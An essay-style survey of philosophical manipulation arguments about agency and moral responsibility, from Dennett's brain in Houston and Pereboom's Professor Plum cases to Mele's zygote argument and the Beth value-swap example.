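Block is less certain about a robot that uses a theory of a particular person's psychology to work out what she would do. To test our intuitions, he imagines replacing the robot's computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, describing how her mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person deduces that she would make the sound "Heraclitus", and makes the voice box produce it. The tiny person is thinking hard and controlling the robot, but doesn't understand the question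 and may never have heard of Heraclitus. So even when a thinker controls a body, the thoughts the body expresses may not be the thinker's own. Block admits that his case against counting such robots as intelligent is incomplete.

### Dennett's brain in Houston

In *Where Am I?*, Daniel Dennett (1978) tells a story about a man, also called Dennett, whose own brain controls his body by radio. The Pentagon wants him to recover a warhead that is stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma, and gives off radiation that harms only brains. Surgeons therefore remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. They replace each connection between brain and body with a pair of radio transceivers, and tell him to think of this as "a mere stretching of the nerves". After the operation he goes to look at his brain. When he switches off its transmitter, he slumps into the arms of the technicians.

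The body of the man in the story is very similar to the one in Peacocke's example. Both have empty skulls, and both move because of radio signals from far away. But few readers would call the man a marionette. He decides to take the warhead's vehicle apart, and his decision moves the hand that holds the cutting torch. If the torch slipped, he would notice and correct it. His decisions begin in him and he guides his movements, so he meets the origination and control conditions.

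The one practical effect of distance is delay. Once his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, Dennett's narrator can hardly follow a moving object with his eyes. Mars is never much less than three light-minutes from Earth, so if The Body tripped on a staircase on Earth, instructions to grab the banister would arrive at least six minutes too late. Peacocke's example has to ignore this. But the delay would be just as much of a problem if The Body's own living brain were on Mars, so it doesn't explain why The Body seems like a puppet.

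The narrator wonders what would happen if he flew to California and robbed a bank. He might be a Californian criminal whose brain was in another state, or a Texan criminal controlling "an accomplice of sorts" by radio. The second description is misleading, because an accomplice has to decide to help, and the narrator's body can't decide anything. He later concludes that he is in two places at once, but also that where he is matters less than he had thought. It matters little here, because he would be the one who robbed the bank in either case.

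While he is working underground, the radio links fail one after another. When the last one breaks, it seems to him that he is in Houston without a body. He can still panic, think about philosophy and plan how to publish his discoveries. The body under Tulsa has a beating heart but does nothing.

The end of the story shows more clearly why distance doesn't matter. Before the mission, the technicians made a computer copy of the narrator's brain, called Hubert. Hubert and the brain both receive all the signals from the narrator's new body, and a switch determines which one controls it. For a long time their outputs are identical, and the narrator notices no difference when he flips the switch. Then the two diverge. The one without control hears his own voice say things he didn't mean to say, and compares the experience to being "possessed". When he gets control back, he complains that the last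 two weeks have been horrible.

Both are in Houston and know equally well what the body is doing, but only one of them is acting through it. According to the causal theory, this was already true before they drifted apart. The body did everything the spare one decided to do, but his decisions had no effect on it, so his sense of control was an illusion. To find out who is acting, then, we should ask whose thinking governs the body, not how far away that thinking happens.

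That still leaves the question of whether anyone is thinking at all. Dennett's narrator tells his own story, so readers never doubt that he has thoughts. But a sufficiently complete table on Mars would make The Body tell the same story in the same words. Anyone who thinks the narrator acts and The Body doesn't must rely on a difference between what happens in his brain and in the computer. Dennett himself would probably not draw this contrast, since he says in a passage Byrne quotes that anything is a true believer if others can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

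### Whether the computer and the body form one agent

Dennett's story suggests an objection to Peacocke. Nobody would expect the narrator's body to be an agent without his brain, so perhaps it is unfair to judge The Body without its computer. Together, the two might be a single agent that does its thinking on Mars. The computer's signals would then be no more a form of outside control than the signals a person's brain sends to her hand.

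The objection is right about where to look for the agent. Cameron also allows that a being might think outside its body, using a computer connected by radio to a robot. But Peacocke has already considered the larger system, and he says that The Body, the computer and the radio links together also lack propositional attitudes. Including the computer adds a table of responses to the system, but it doesn't make any of the entries beliefs. If the computer worked like Hubert, which reproduces the structure of a human brain, the whole system would have a much better claim to be one agent.

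Including the Martians or Block's programmers would add thinkers to the whole, but not ones who control what it does. If the string machine misunderstands a question, the programmers can't notice and correct the mistake, because nothing from the conversation reaches them. Formal accounts of agency also have to draw a boundary around the agent, and the control condition suggests a reasonable way to do it. An agent includes whatever receives information about how its body is moving and uses it to correct those movements. On this approach, the narrator includes the brain in Houston. The Body and its computer belong to one agent, which doesn't include the Martians who built the Body and left.

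On this approach, the man who controlled a woman's every thought and movement was the one who walked to the shop, because he did the correcting. He used her body much as Dennett's narrator uses his own, but hers already had someone in it. Like the spare Dennett, she may have experienced the whole walk without taking it herself.

Even if Peacocke is right that The Body and its computer don't think, they may still act in a modest way. We can say that Frankfurt's spider moves its own legs without deciding whether it has beliefs. Apart from the delay, The Body and its computer steer round puddles and recover from stumbles at least as well as a spider. The causal theory would still not count this as action. On Frankfurt's view, it is action if the whole system guides the movement, but not if only a mechanism inside it does, like the one that widens a person's pupils. The table seems more like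 such a mechanism, but it is hard to say what the spider has that the table lacks.

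## Plum and the neuroscientists: control from moment to moment

Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones persuaded many philosophers that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. They then asked what makes someone the source of his actions in the way responsibility requires. According to *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014), the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists about this now depends largely on one kind of argument, which uses cases where somebody manipulates a person into acting.

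Richard Taylor gave an early version in 1963. He imagined that a physiologist had wired him to an instrument and could give him any volition by pressing a button. One button makes him will to kick, and his foot kicks. Another, pressed while he holds a rifle, makes him will to squeeze the trigger, and a passer-by falls dead. His body does what he wills, which is all that the compatibilists he had in mind required, but Taylor called this "the perfect description of a puppet".

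Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is a more careful successor to Taylor's. He published it in 1995 and gave it its standard form in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He wants to show that nobody in a deterministic world is morally responsible. But much of the debate about his first case concerns the prior question of whether the man in it is an agent at all.

### The four cases

In every case Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over. The cases differ in what lies behind his thinking.

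In Case 1, neuroscientists created Plum and can manipulate him with something like radio. They are "directly producing his every state from moment to moment", and just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a series of buttons that makes his reasoning egoistic. In Case 2, neuroscientists created him but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in an often egoistic way, which leads him to kill White in the circumstances he eventually meets. In Case 3, his family and community trained him to be equally egoistic when he was too young to prevent it. In Case 4, he was raised normally in a deterministic world, and the same egoistic reasoning leads him to kill White.

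Pereboom intends Plum to meet the same compatibilist conditions for free action in all four cases:

- He acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. This condition comes from David Hume and A. J. Ayer.
- His desire to kill White agrees with his second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. This is Frankfurt's condition.
- His reasoning is moderately responsive to reasons, so it would have led to a different choice in some situations where his reasons were different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed this.
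- He can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them, and he usually does when his selfish reasons are weaker than they are here. This is Jay Wallace's condition.

In Case 1, Plum meets the condition about character in a rather odd way. Killing White is in character for him because the neuroscientists often make him egoistic.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

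1. Plum is not free and morally responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 can explain in a principled way why he would be responsible in the later case of the pair but not in the earlier one.
3. So Plum is not free and morally responsible in Case 4.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of our reaction to the earlier cases is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he decides. This is just as true in Case 4, where Plum is like anyone else in a deterministic world, so if the argument works, compatibilism is false.

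An obvious answer is that other people are behind Plum's decision in the first three cases, while nobody is behind it in Case 4. William Lycan said that what we object to in such stories is precisely that the victim is someone else's puppet. Pereboom replies by imagining a machine that forms by chance and does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did. Plum seems no more responsible than before. A compatibilist could add a rule that excuses the victims of both people and machines, but Pereboom thinks its only purpose would be to save compatibilism.

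Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) treats this extra case as pivotal. If we excuse Plum when a machine controls him by accident, then our reaction didn't depend on another agent's involvement, and Pereboom doesn't need his claim about the best explanation.

The machine case, like that of the electrical discharge that sent a woman out for milk, suggests that Plum's agency doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the result.

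McKenna distinguishes two ways for compatibilists to resist the manipulation argument. They can give a hard-line reply, denying that the manipulated person clearly lacks responsibility. Or they can give a soft-line reply, accepting that he isn't responsible but pointing to a difference between him and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

### Demetriou's objection

The most influential soft-line reply to Case 1 is Demetriou's *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010). She notices that Plum and the neuroscientists seem to be competing for control. The neuroscientists produce Plum's every state, but Plum is also supposed to regulate his own behaviour, and he can't do that unless his states affect what he does.

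If Plum's own states are enough to produce each later state, the neuroscientists' signals only duplicate what would have happened anyway. He would have killed White without them, and there seems to be no reason to excuse him. If instead the neuroscientists give him whatever thoughts they like, regardless of what his earlier thoughts would have led to, he is clearly not responsible. But then he doesn't regulate his behaviour either, so he no longer meets the compatibilist conditions. Demetriou calls this the Causal Control Dilemma.

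She then argues that if the neuroscientists win, Plum isn't an agent. In Case 4, the thought that White is in his way helps produce the thought of killing her, which helps produce a plan. In Case 1, the neuroscientists produce each of these thoughts separately, and none of them helps produce the next. We could compare Plum's mind to a film, where a frame of a man raising his fist comes before a frame of the punch landing but doesn't cause it, because the projector produces both. Demetriou calls this suppressive manipulation, since it suppresses the power of Plum's states to cause anything.

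When the man with the device produced the woman's decision and her steps separately, her decision didn't affect her legs. Plum's thoughts don't even affect one another.

Fischer and Ravizza had already suggested that someone like Plum might not be a coherent self. Pereboom answered that Plum's mental states could be exactly like those of a person nobody manipulates. Demetriou can accept this, and even that Plum has a unified consciousness, because two minds can contain the same thoughts in the same order even if the earlier thoughts produce the later ones in only one of them. Plum might be as sure that he is deciding as Dennett's narrator was that he controlled a body the computer was running.

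In Demetriou's hardest case, the neuroscientists give Plum only the states that his earlier states would have caused without them. She first says that Plum would be responsible, but later decides that this depends on why they give him those states. If Plum's current state causes them to press the right button, they are an unusual link in his own chain of thought, and he is an agent. But if they press it for their own reasons and happen to choose the thought he would have had anyway, his earlier states don't cause that thought. McKenna had suggested that the neuroscientists could be a kind of prosthetic that connects Plum with the world, but he also let them steer Plum when they wished, so Demetriou thinks Plum isn't an agent in McKenna's version.

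She thinks Case 2 has the same defect. Pereboom says it only adds a delay between the neuroscientists' work and its effects, so she takes the program to control Plum state by state, as the buttons did. She admits that Case 2 can also be read as one where the neuroscientists build a man and let him go. He would then be as much an agent as anyone, and her objection would not apply. She considers this a different argument, related to Alfred Mele's story about a person designed to perform a future act.

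If Demetriou is right, Plum is a conduit in the first case of Pereboom's series. The neuroscientists' decision that White should die takes effect through Plum, who never makes a decision of his own. We excuse him for much the same reason that we excuse a staff, but that reason doesn't apply to people whose thoughts do cause one another.

### One press of a button

Pereboom changed the case in his 2014 book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. He explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Case 1 has to preserve Plum's agency and also make it plausible that he isn't responsible. Constant direct manipulation makes it hard to preserve his agency.

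In the new version, the neuroscientists press a button once, just before Plum begins to reason. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know it will lead him to decide to kill White. He would not have killed her without their intervention. But he does the reasoning himself, and he still reasons in character, because he is often egoistic and sometimes strongly so.

Pereboom compares the button with influences everyone is subject to. Disappointing news can make people behave badly, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly, but nobody thinks they stop being agents as a result. If a smell can affect someone's reasoning without taking it over, a button should be able to as well.

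Fischer suspected that Plum's egoism in this version might be irresistible. In reply, Pereboom supposes that the neuroscientists can measure egoism in units, and calculate that 15 is the fewest that will guarantee the murder. Extra units are expensive, so they induce exactly 15. If a good journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, guaranteeing the murder would have taken 16, and White would have lived. So 15 units guarantee the decision in the actual circumstances, but not in slightly happier ones.

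Eddy Nahmias raised another worry, that we may be assuming the neuroscientists would have turned up the dial if Plum had been kinder. Pereboom therefore stipulates that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units, and that they have no other way to produce the decision.

This detail matters for agency because the neuroscientists intend the murder and can predict it with certainty, but could do nothing if Plum started to have doubts. He considers his reasons, one thought leads to another, and different reasons might have led him to a different decision. That seems to be enough for him to make up his own mind.

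It is less clear that Plum should escape blame. Matheson says that a man with Plum's selfish habits might just as easily have killed White after seeing a motivational poster with the words "just do it". A compatibilist would hardly excuse him because of the poster, so it is hard to see why the button should excuse Plum. Pereboom's two aims conflict, because the less the neuroscientists do, the more clearly Plum is an agent and the weaker the case for excusing him.

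### Matheson's defence of the original case

Matheson thinks Pereboom gave up the original Case 1 too soon. On his reading, the neuroscientists begin by giving Plum an egoistic state that replaces whatever he was thinking. They choose this state because it will lead towards the murder, so they have no reason to destroy its effects. They then monitor his brain and, when one state isn't quite enough to produce the next, supply what is missing. Matheson calls them causal enforcers. They are like a friend who badgers us into doing something we have already agreed to do, when neither her badgering nor our agreement would have been enough alone.

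He points out that thoughts never produce other thoughts on their own. A hungry man looks in his fridge, sees a cake and decides to eat it. His hunger would not have led to that decision if the fridge had been empty, but the decision is still his. The outside world always supplies some of the causes of what we think, and Matheson's neuroscientists supply some of them in its place.

Matheson also denies that suppressing someone's earlier thoughts has to undermine that person's agency. If he is thinking about Pereboom's argument and hears his window smash, he stops thinking about the argument and starts wondering whether someone is breaking in, but he is still an agent. It also can't matter that the neuroscientists work inside Plum's skull, since they could get the same result from outside with a poison and a series of subsonic sounds.

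The window example is convincing for a single interruption. After the crash, Matheson works out for himself what to do. If someone also supplied each of his later thoughts, he would not be working anything out. So the example better supports the claim that Plum is an agent in Pereboom's new version, where the neuroscientists intervene only once, than in the original.

The cake is a less helpful comparison because it doesn't become more tempting when the hungry man remembers his diet and starts to close the fridge. The enforcers, by contrast, would learn that Plum's thoughts had drifted away from murder and bring him back. They would be correcting his reasoning to suit their own purposes, and the more often they did it, the less of the reasoning would be his. If they never needed to do it after the first push, they would be like Black, who waits while Jones decides.

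Demetriou had said that the neuroscientists press their buttons for independent reasons and are free to choose which state to cause. Matheson replies that compatibilists must allow that the neuroscientists' choices may be determined, possibly by Plum's states. He adds that if she means the neuroscientists have a freedom that determinism rules out, she has conceded that it is better than the kind compatibilists offer. This reply seems to miss what is important in her point. A prison guard whose choices are determined still decides when the prisoners eat, according to his own aims. Similarly, Plum's states may affect what the neuroscientists do without the neuroscientists' aims becoming Plum's.

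Matheson describes a coherent case where Plum's thoughts help to cause his later ones. But he does so by weakening the original description, since the neuroscientists now only help to produce most of Plum's states. Unusually for a compatibilist, he can't bring himself to believe that Plum is responsible in the original Case 1, and he thinks compatibilists still need to answer Pereboom.

### Buckareff on intentions that pass through someone else

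Buckareff argues in the journal *Ergo* that Plum doesn't exercise intentional agency even in the new version, where the neuroscientists press the button once. He compares the case to a deviant causal chain, like the one from the climber's wish to his loosened grip.

His model is another example of Peacocke's, from 1979. A neurophysiologist can tell from Peacocke's brain what Peacocke intends to do, and decides on this occasion to produce the nerve impulses that will carry it out. Peacocke's body moves as he meant it to. But it was up to the neurophysiologist whether it moved, so the movement doesn't seem to be Peacocke's action. John Bishop called causal chains like this heteromesial, meaning that they pass through the intentional action of a second agent. Buckareff concentrates on those in which the second agent can ensure the result.

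He thinks Plum is in the same position. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists know this and intervene to make sure he decides to kill her, so his intention leads to his decision by way of their intentions. On Buckareff's theory, a person exercises agency only if he acquires an intention from within, in response to reasons, and then guides the process himself until he has carried it out. Plum meets the first requirement because he set out to decide, but he fails the second because the neuroscientists guide his deliberation towards their goal.

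This explanation does not depend on determinism. Buckareff says Plum would still not be exercising agency if the neuroscientists had only made the decision more likely. In Case 4 the process is deterministic, but no one else is guiding it, so Plum exercises agency.

An opponent might say that the neuroscientists are only one more cause in the process. Buckareff allows that some additional causes are harmless. Suppose part of Plum's brain is damaged, and an implant does that part's work whenever he needs to make a decision. The implant serves his aims and has become part of him, so he still decides. The neuroscientists would be like the implant if they had promised always to help him achieve whatever he wanted, but they are pursuing a goal of their own.

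Buckareff's account is close to the origination condition, and it seems right about the original Case 1, where someone else directs each step of Plum's thinking. It is less convincing about the new version. Peacocke's neurophysiologist replaces the link between an intention and a movement, so if he left, Peacocke's arm would not move. Pereboom's neuroscientists replace nothing, and Plum could carry on deliberating if they left after pressing the button. Buckareff writes that any feedback ultimately loops back to the neuroscientists, but they cannot use it when their equipment stops at 15 units.

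Buckareff's treatment of bad news also causes difficulties. He accepts that a man whose team has lost still exercises agency when he behaves worse than usual, partly because no one is using the news to produce a particular outcome. But suppose a colleague who hates White tells Plum the score, knowing that it will tip him into killing her. Buckareff's objection to the neuroscientists seems to apply to the colleague too, yet Plum surely still makes the decision. Buckareff could reply that the button, unlike the news, bypasses Plum's understanding, but it would also do so if it were pressed accidentally when it fell off a shelf.

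Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, offers a more moderate soft-line reply. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking. Similarly, Plum keeps his ability to deliberate and decide based on reasons, but the neuroscientists mask it. Turyn argues that this masking explains Plum's lack of responsibility better than determinism does. Determinism isn't a mask, because even if determinism guarantees that a glass will never break, the glass can still be fragile with nothing protecting it.

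Masks also come in degrees. A man who is shoved may lose his balance but still be able to choose between falling into a pile of rubbish and stamping on another man's foot. Turyn uses this to explain why he might deserve some blame, but less than usual. Degrees of masking also suggest a sensible way to think about agency in Case 1, since Plum's ability to reason could be fully masked when the neuroscientists supply every thought and only slightly masked when they press a button once.

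### McKenna's hard-line reply

Michael McKenna takes the opposite approach in *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008) and in his later paper. He thinks Case 1 can be read charitably, so that the manipulation constitutes Plum's agency rather than subverting it. Plum's thoughts depend on an unusual mechanism, but everyone's thoughts depend on some mechanism, and this one might be what makes Plum a thinking person.

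McKenna advises compatibilists against relying on soft-line replies. Such a reply may show that a particular victim of manipulation fails to meet some condition, but Pereboom can usually revise the story so that the victim meets it. Compatibilists could stop this only by showing that nobody can artificially reproduce the deterministic causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do that. Pereboom's revision after Demetriou's objection is a good example of this pattern.

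McKenna then takes the four cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum has grown up as other people do. He can feel remorse or pride about killing White, and he can resent other people or be grateful to them. The two sides disagree about whether he is responsible, so a fair-minded person should begin by saying that it isn't clear that he is not. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, we should say the same about Case 1. McKenna claims only this much, and he doesn't have to prove that Plum is responsible, because Pereboom's argument depends on the premise that he isn't.

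Pereboom answered that an open-minded person should let clear cases guide her judgment about unclear ones, and that Cases 1 and 2 are clearer than Case 4. McKenna admits that they are some evidence, but offers other cases as evidence against Pereboom's conclusion. A religious conversion or the birth of a child can change people profoundly without their choosing it. He also describes a woman called Ann, who as a child saw a parent die slowly while undergoing an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that nobody should squander life. She regards this history as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for acting on the values it gave her. Pereboom concedes that having to deny her responsibility counts against his view.

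Ann's history helps McKenna more with the new version of Case 1 than with the original. Her parent's illness shaped her values, but she has done her own thinking since. McKenna also objects to Taylor's comparison of his victim to a puppet, since puppets have no inner life. That is true, but it doesn't answer Demetriou, who can grant Plum all the remorse and pride McKenna describes and still ask whether the remorse affects what Plum thinks next.

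The table shows where each philosopher stands on Case 1.

| | Does Plum act? | Is he responsible? | Which premise is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | Yes | No | Neither |
| Matheson | Yes, since his thoughts help to cause later ones | No | Neither, as far as he can show |
| Demetriou | No, if the neuroscientists control each state | No | The no-difference premise, between Cases 2 and 3 |
| Buckareff | No | No | The no-difference premise, between Cases 1 and 2 |
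| Turyn | Yes, but with his abilities masked | No | The no-difference premise, between Cases 1 and 2 |
| McKenna | Yes | It isn't clear that he is not | The premise that he is not responsible in Case 1 |

Demetriou and McKenna disagree partly because Demetriou imagines a Plum whose thoughts do nothing, while McKenna imagines one whose thoughts work normally but have a strange origin. If we take the original Case 1 literally, Demetriou seems right that the no-difference premise is false, because Plum lacks a working chain of thought only in that case. In the new version he has one, so a compatibilist would do better to question whether he escapes responsibility.

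### How much outside causing reasoning can bear

Everyone in the table assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that determinism leaves agency intact, but Steward does not. On her view, if the button makes the murder causally certain, Plum has nothing left to settle and so doesn't act, and the same is true in Case 4. Buckareff notes that an incompatibilist could use her view to turn Pereboom's argument into one against agency itself. This is consistent, but it makes the neuroscientists unimportant, since determinism would have removed Plum's agency without them.

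If determinism does leave room for agency, other people can make Plum start thinking about White, put him in a bad mood, give his selfish reasons more weight, and know for certain what he will conclude, all without preventing the conclusion from being his, provided that he reaches it by reasoning.

Suppose Plum wants to kill White for her money. If remembering that she had left everything to a museum would lead him to give up the murder as pointless, he has been reasoning, no matter who prompted him to start. If he would go on planning it anyway because the neuroscientists were already sending him the next thought by radio, he has only been having thoughts in a sensible order. The control condition can therefore apply to thinking as well as to bodily movement. A piece of reasoning belongs to a person if his own grasp of the reasons guides it and could correct it as it goes.

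Matheson's enforcers show that this can be a matter of degree. Most of an afternoon's deliberation is still Plum's if they correct him once, but very little of it is if they correct him at almost every step. It is hard to say exactly where he would stop deciding, or how much help a child can have with a drawing before it is no longer the child's.

The point at which the controller intervenes also matters. The woman with the planted decision originated only her walk. In Pereboom's new version, the neuroscientists change how much weight Plum gives his selfish reasons, but leave him to make the decision. He is the origin of both the decision and the killing on the nearest-cause reading of the origination condition, but of neither on the no-controller reading, since the neuroscientists intend and cause both.

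The nearest-cause reading gives the more believable answer. Plum thought about whether to kill White and decided to, although he wouldn't have if the neuroscientists had left him alone. Their interference may be a good reason not to blame him, but it doesn't make the decision someone else's.

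## Ernie: a person designed to perform a future act

Pereboom's neuroscientists, even when they press their button only once, interfere with a man who already has a mind. Alfred Mele's best-known example, from his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, moves the interference back to before the man is born. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows the laws of nature and the exact state of everything. She wants a certain event, E, to happen in thirty years. She deduces that a particular zygote, if assembled in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring about E by performing an act, A. So she assembles the zygote and does not intervene again. Thirty years later Ernie thinks it over, judges that A is the best thing to do, and does it.

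Mele doesn't say what A and E are. Suppose A is Ernie lending his sister some money and E is the opening of her bakery.

Mele gives Ernie everything he thinks a person needs to be responsible if compatibilism is true. Ernie is healthy, well informed and good at deliberating. He regularly exercises self-control, and nobody has coerced him into his attitudes. He also does not act on any "unsheddable" value, roughly one that a person cannot get rid of or much weaken at the time.

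Mele later adds that anyone who fixes Ernie's zygote in such a universe also fixes everything he will do, so Diana may have planned his whole life and not only the loan. Mele also makes Diana insane, with no grasp of morality. This rules out the suggestion that Ernie escapes responsibility only because Diana bears it.

### The zygote argument

In its later wording, the argument runs roughly like this:

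1. Ernie is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, it makes no significant difference to people's responsibility whether their zygotes were produced as Ernie's was or in the normal way.
3. So nobody who develops from a normal human zygote in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything.

To support the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in Mary in the normal way. It grows into Bernie, who does exactly what Ernie does. Neither man had any say in what produced his zygote, what the rest of the universe was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are. Mele is undecided about the first premise, but he thinks it is the one compatibilists should reject.

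Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, objects to the original wording of the first premise, that Ernie is not free "because of the way his zygote was produced". He asks which feature of its production is supposed to matter. If it is determinism, the argument assumes its conclusion. If it is determinism combined with Diana's design, then ordinary people in a deterministic universe, who were not designed, lack part of what makes Ernie unfree, and the second premise is false.

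The remaining answer is that the design is enough by itself. To test this, Kearns describes an Ernie whose universe isn't deterministic. Every few seconds there is a small chance that he will become incapacitated, but he never does, and he carries out Diana's whole plan. If this Ernie is unfree, determinism can't be the reason, and it is no longer clear why we should compare him with people whose actions are determined but whom nobody designed.

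This is a good objection to the original wording. It is weaker against the later wording, which says only that Ernie isn't responsible, without saying why. People can reasonably be surer of a verdict than of its explanation. But someone with no firm view about Ernie, like Mele himself, gets little help from the argument.

### What Ernie does for himself

The argument concerns responsibility, and people who accept its first premise can still think that Ernie acts. The example works only if he does, because if he were like a man carried off by the wind, his case wouldn't test compatibilist claims about free action.

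He has also had thirty years of ordinary life. He learned to walk by trying and falling, and he learned from experience that his sister pays her debts. Before he lends her the money, he reads her business plan. If she had forgotten to include the rent, he would have noticed and asked about it, and a bad enough answer would have changed his mind.

Ernie is still a man who refuses to lend money to businesses that can't pay their rent, even if the past and the laws guaranteed that she would include the rent and so could never have forgotten it. If she had been going to forget it, Diana would have known and made a different zygote, but that only tells us how Diana plans.

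Like the programmers of Block's string machine, Diana worked out in advance exactly what would happen. But the programmers thought of the replies themselves, whereas Diana deduced what Ernie would conclude from his own reasons, and he never consults her deduction. Their reasons can also differ, since he wants to help his sister, while Diana may just like the smell of bread.

Ernie is therefore a good test of the three readings of the origination condition. On the uncaused reading, nothing begins in Ernie, Bernie or anyone else in a deterministic universe, so Diana makes no difference. On the nearest-cause reading, both the decision and the loan begin in Ernie, because his own judgment leads to the decision, which leads to the loan.

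On the no-controller reading, by contrast, the loan doesn't begin in Ernie, because Diana both intends and causes it. If she planned his whole life, he has never done anything, not even tied his shoes. Yet Bernie, who has the same brain and ties his shoes in the same way, has been acting since childhood. This reading wrongly makes Ernie only a conduit. Although Diana's wish for a bakery takes effect through him and he is not its source, he is the source of the decision to lend the money, which he reached by thinking about his sister and her plan.

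As with persuasion, defenders of the no-controller reading could narrow it to exclude only controllers who bypass the subject's judgment. Ernie would then satisfy it, because Diana's plan works only if he judges for himself. He also meets the control condition, because he would correct a wrong amount he had typed into the bank's form, whereas Diana has given up any chance to correct him. Steward would deny that Ernie acts, but she would also deny that Bernie does.

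### Does Diana's plan matter?

The philosopher Robyn Waller argued in 2014 that compatibilists can accept the first premise of the zygote argument and reject the second. In her view, Ernie differs significantly from Bernie because of Diana's "effective intention", one that brings about what she intends. Buckareff mentions several philosophers who take this kind of approach, in which Diana has the executive role and Ernie carries out her plan.

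Waller's principle is that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else intends him to do it and intervenes to bring it about, unless he deliberately gave the other person that intention. How much less depends on the influence. A friend who suggests a murder to a violent man already considering it hardly reduces the man's guilt. Diana's influence extends to everything Ernie does, so Waller thinks it greatly reduces Ernie's responsibility, perhaps to nothing.

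Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, had already argued that such intentions are irrelevant. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. They have a son, Ernie, who performs A thirty years later in a deterministic universe. Nobody would think that the failed contraception affects whether Ernie is responsible. Fischer then changes the story in steps. The couple want a child, then they want a particular kind of child, and finally they intend Ernie to perform A and conceive him at a time they believe will ensure that he does. Fischer thinks that none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, which has a more "local" basis in how he comes to act as an adult. He thinks that replacing the couple with Diana makes no difference either.

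In Fischer's second example, a random-number generator at a fertility clinic determines which of two women will receive a zygote, and a robot with no goals implants it in Mary. The rest of the process is deterministic. If Diana sneaked into the clinic and implanted the same zygote herself, with detailed plans for the child, Fischer can't see why the resulting man would be any less responsible.

Fischer calls the dispute over Ernie's responsibility a stalemate and doesn't claim to have proved compatibilism. Someone who starts with Diana may conclude that Ernie isn't responsible and extend this to the couple's son, while someone who starts with the couple may conclude that their son is responsible and extend this to Ernie. Whether Ernie is an agent is easier to settle, because hearing about Diana first gives us little reason to think that he doesn't deliberate or decide.

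Waller answers that Fischer treats all intentions alike, when only some, like Diana's, guarantee the result. But Fischer's couple end up believing they guarantee the result, and Diana herself replaces the robot in his second example. Waller therefore needs to explain why an effective intention should matter.

Waller compares two shoplifters who steal the same bracelet. Hanna's mother trained her from childhood to steal, and she regularly feels the urge, though she can resist it if a police officer is nearby. Anna has had no such training and gives in to a passing temptation. Hanna seems less to blame, and Waller thinks this is because Hanna would have refrained only if things had been quite different, whereas a small change would have stopped Anna. She thinks Ernie is like Hanna in this respect and Bernie is like Anna.

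Hanna may well deserve less blame, but her mother's intention doesn't seem to be the reason. The urge would have been just as hard to resist if a head injury had caused it. Anything that is hard for Ernie, by contrast, is equally hard for Bernie. Neither would make the loan if the line about rent were missing. Ernie's refusal seems more remote than Bernie's only if we imagine that Diana would have made sure of the loan anyway, but she does nothing more after making the zygote.

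Waller also concedes a point that weakens her case. Suppose Diana finds the zygote already formed, works out what it will lead to, and lets it grow because she wants E to happen. Waller accepts that Ernie may then deserve as much praise or blame as he would have without Diana, because she hasn't intervened. But Diana has the same knowledge and wish as in the original case, and Ernie has the same life. It is hard to believe that he is much less responsible because Diana put the atoms together herself.

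Even if Waller is right, it doesn't follow that the loan is Diana's act. Waller's principle is about how much blame or praise Ernie deserves for what he does, so it presupposes that he does it. We might say loosely that Diana opened the bakery, just as Jones may have killed Clifford by getting Smith to shoot him. But Diana didn't lend anyone money, and Jones didn't fire the gun.

Many people still feel that Ernie isn't responsible. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* reports a later suggestion of Fischer's that such reactions are about a person's autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. Ernie's life may well seem less his own once we know that someone planned it. He could reasonably object to that and still have decided to make the loan.

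### Beth's values

Fischer looks for the basis of responsibility in the adult Ernie, but that leaves open how much of the adult's past is relevant. According to Frankfurt, if someone acts on a desire he fully supports, and the desire fits the rest of his mind, it doesn't matter how he came to have it. Mele calls this view internalism. He defends externalism, the view that two people can be in the same state of mind and do the same thing, yet differ in responsibility because of their histories.

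In an early example, Mele imagines that Beth receives the values of her colleague Ann, a tireless philosopher (not McKenna's Ann). *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) describes a similar case in which Beth is a student with many interests. Her professor can't persuade her to spend all her time studying, so he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip, weighs the reasons for each, and stays at home.

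Mele also tells a grimmer version. Beth was a selfish and rather cruel teenager who worked hard to improve, and she is now so gentle that she hates the thought of killing a fly. Chuck enjoys killing people, and he deliberately hardened himself until he felt no guilt. One night, psychologists replace Beth's values with Chuck's but leave her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but it fits all her new values, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon. The psychologists restore her old values the following night.

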